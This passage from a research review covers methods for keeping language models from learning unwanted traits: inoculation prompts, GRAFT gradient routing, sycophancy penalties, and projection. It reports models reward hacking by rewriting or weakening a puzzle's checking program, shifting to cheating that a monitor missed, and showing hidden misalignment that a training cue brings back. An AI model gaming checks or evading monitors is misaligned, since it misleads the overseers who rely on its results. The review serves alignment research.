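The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples in three datasets that cause it. The broad misalignment almost disappeared, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The prompt had to describe the behaviour, and a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the errors in the code had no effect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reduced the misaligned answers caused by training on insecure code from 4.75% to none in 800, and to none again in two further runs. But the share of their models' code that was insecure also fell,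 from about 28% to 10%, so the models learned less of the narrow behaviour.

The most relevant test for tics is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewarded answers for being both playful and brief, and asked for brevity during training. The model learned almost as much playfulness as it would have without that request, but almost no brevity. However, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a case from the same work in which inoculating against playfulness also stopped a model from learning empathy.

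An inoculation prompt can reduce the pressure to learn a trait during training only if it makes the model show that trait. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many inoculation prompts fail to do this, possibly because the untrained model refuses to misbehave.

The more serious weakness is that if the model learns the trait as a response to a prompt, a similar prompt may bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model misaligned again. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that Dubiński and colleagues found the same hidden misalignment after inoculation as after mixing in harmless data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt contained the cue from training, and prompts that negated the cue often had a similar effect.

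*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) proposes using a single invented token as the inoculation prompt and leaving that token's embedding out of the released model, so that no user can type it. This removes the easiest way to trigger the disposition, but the weights that respond to the token remain, and someone who can edit the activations might find another way to trigger it.

### Confining the trait to weights that can be deleted

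Gradient routing gives the trait a location on purpose. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It uses a gradient mask like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain selected neurons, except that the mask now depends on the example:

change in weight i = −η × mᵢ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for that weight, η is the step size, and mᵢ is 0 or 1. On examples that show the trait, mᵢ is 1 only for a reserved set of weights, so only those weights can learn from these examples. The developer deletes the reserved weights after training.

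The original version masked gradients as they passed back through the activations, which also disturbed the updates to other weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) masks the gradients of the weights themselves, which avoids that problem.

Ward and colleagues' version, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to every MLP layer of a finished model, one to be kept and one to be deleted, and freezes the rest of the model. Both sets are active while the model generates answers for training. A monitor flags some of the bad answers, and these update only the set to be deleted, at double strength. Other answers update both sets. The model also trains on a separate task with only the set to be kept switched on, so that it works without the other.

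Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with puzzles in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, then returns its solution and the program that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by solving an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first method. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the check and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have wrongly concluded that the cheating had stopped.

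With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers before the deletion and almost never afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start, measured on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible. In a control where both sets of neurons learned from every answer, deleting one set still left cheating at about 22%, so the routing mattered as well as the deletion.

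One of their smaller experiments studied a behaviour close to a verbal tic. A model with 135 million parameters answered questions such as what colour a banana is. A right answer earned 1 point, and each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" earned another 0.1. The monitor missed "indeed", so penalising the words it flagged produced a model that said "indeed" all the time. Across six such toy tasks, GRAFT left less of the unwanted behaviour than any other method, although in these tasks the neurons meant to be kept were also trained partly with the penalty.

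In the largest test, Qwen3-32B was trained on recorded coding sessions. Half of them contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model did not cheat in any of 99 tasks, while the untrained model and a model trained only on the honest sessions each cheated in roughly 30%. Without that prompt, most of the models cheated in fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the methods were hard to tell apart. Each result comes from a single training run.

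With GRAFT, the developer may delete neurons that contain something useful, and a simple penalty often gave better performance on the task itself than GRAFT did.

### Can it work for a trait nobody labelled?

These experiments suggest that a developer doesn't have to label every example. If a monitor had flagged "goblin" and "gremlin" in OpenAI's training but missed "raccoon", the tendency to mention raccoons might still have been stored in the same neurons and removed with them. Ward and colleagues are unsure why the effects of unflagged examples are stored with those of flagged ones, and they warn that this can fail. The developer also has to suspect the tendency before training starts, and OpenAI found the cause of the goblins too late to change the data and rewards for GPT-5.5.

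A model can learn a trait from training data that contains almost no examples of it to label. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of training in which OLMo 3, an open model, learns to prefer one answer in each pair over the other. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones. The training still made OLMo 3 much more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected. The suspected cause is that most of the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model. The large model is over ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and training on pairs may teach the difference between them even when no single answer shows it.

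Filtering and inoculation therefore had little to work on. Removing 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe had flagged lowered sycophancy only slightly. Filtering, inoculation and changes to the reward all did about as well as simply training more gently, which gives up some of the benefit of training along with the sycophancy. Preventative steering did better. The best results came from a penalty on reliance:

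total loss = task loss + λ × (average of ν²)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ν estimates how much the model's preference between two answers depends on its reading along the sycophancy direction. The best version of this estimate multiplies that reading by the preference's sensitivity to it, much like the attribution scores used to rank latents. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its starting level while the model kept almost all the gains from training. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

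The penalty doesn't stop the model from representing sycophancy, so a new probe could still detect it perfectly after training. The model can presumably still recognise flattery or write dialogue for a flatterer, which is an advantage over concept erasure.

So the developer doesn't need labelled examples, but still needs to know which trait to look for. Fel and colleagues tried to automate that step too, on chest X-rays. In their training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and nobody else did, so a classifier could learn to look for drains. They asked a language model, without giving it labels for drains, to inspect 120 sparse-autoencoder latents and pick out those that looked irrelevant to the disease. In several versions of the method, penalising the classifier for relying on those latents raised accuracy on the worst-served group of patients from 33.3% to at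 least 56.0%, the accuracy achieved with balanced training data. A similar search might reveal that a language model was learning about goblins from unrelated examples, but deciding what is irrelevant is harder for good conversation than for diagnosing a collapsed lung.

### When training finds another way

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that blocking a trait eventually fails, though it might seem simpler than supplying the trait or giving it a place of its own. In its example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate-speak learns both the maths and the pirate-speak. A developer could project the pirate directions out of the gradient, but the training examples still reward talking like a pirate, so the model learns another way to do it.

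The essay gives no experiment for this claim. Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, later analysed a small linear model. A first layer turns the inputs into a vector, a fixed projection P removes the directions that carry the unwanted input, and a final layer reads the rest using weights w. The first layer's weights for the unwanted input, W_u, then change at the rate

dW_u/dt = −(Pw) × average(δ·x_u)

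where x_u is the unwanted input and δ measures the error in the prediction. The average stays away from zero as long as x_u would help to reduce the error. W_u therefore grows along Pw, which the projection does not block and which the final layer already reads. If the vector has two entries and the projection deletes the first, the pirate signal begins to grow in the second from the first step of training.

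They saw something similar in a model that had to distinguish land birds from water birds when the background always indicated the correct answer. Projecting the background out could leave it encoded in products of features, as in the earlier irony example. Nadaf also lists two published penalties that training bypassed. One was Anthropic's penalty on a trait direction. The other, on misalignment latents, failed during a second pass through the data.

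But projection has worked in some experiments. Drake and Eberstadt trained a small add-on to the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while projecting a misalignment direction out of the activations. When they tested the model without the projection, 1.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% after training with a random direction projected out. Nadaf's projection during training, which reduced misalignment to zero but sacrificed the narrow task, also held through a second pass.

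These runs were short, so they may not show what happens "eventually", which may explain part of the disagreement. What the developer projects also matters. Goodfire's objection is strongest against projecting a direction out of the weight updates, and doing so made no difference in Nadaf's study.

### Why adding, subtracting and projecting differ

Drake and Eberstadt also steered away from the misalignment direction during training, this time while training all the weights on bad medical advice. Over three runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rate of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. At 32 billion parameters, the rate rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Steering with random directions of the same strength left the rate at or below its usual level, so general disturbance did not cause the increase.

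We would expect this from the flattery example. If the developer subtracts 3 during training, the weights have to contribute 6 to reach the required reading of 3, so the reading rises to 6 when the subtraction stops.

| During training | What the weights learn to contribute | Reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 3 |
| Add 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Project the direction out | Nothing along this direction, perhaps something along another | 0, but the trait may return by another route |

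Projection behaves differently because it fixes the reading at 0 whatever the weights contribute. A larger contribution no longer reduces the loss, so training does not favour one. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) recommends steering against a desired concept during training to teach it more strongly.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest a different explanation. With insecure code, they think the misaligned persona is a shortcut for a model with little capacity to learn, so blocking it makes training find a narrower solution. With openly bad medical advice, they think the persona is part of a solution spread through many weights, and training compensates for any push against it. They may be right, but their two experiments differed in the operation (subtracting the direction or projecting it out) as well as in the data and the number of weights trained. Nadaf notes that when they projected the direction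 out at two model sizes, misalignment fell in both, so the operation looks like the more important difference.

Even when prevention works, it protects a model only during the training in which the developer applies it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) intervened earlier, by changing the pretraining text. This made some of the four models tested behave better before fine-tuning, but all four still became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice.
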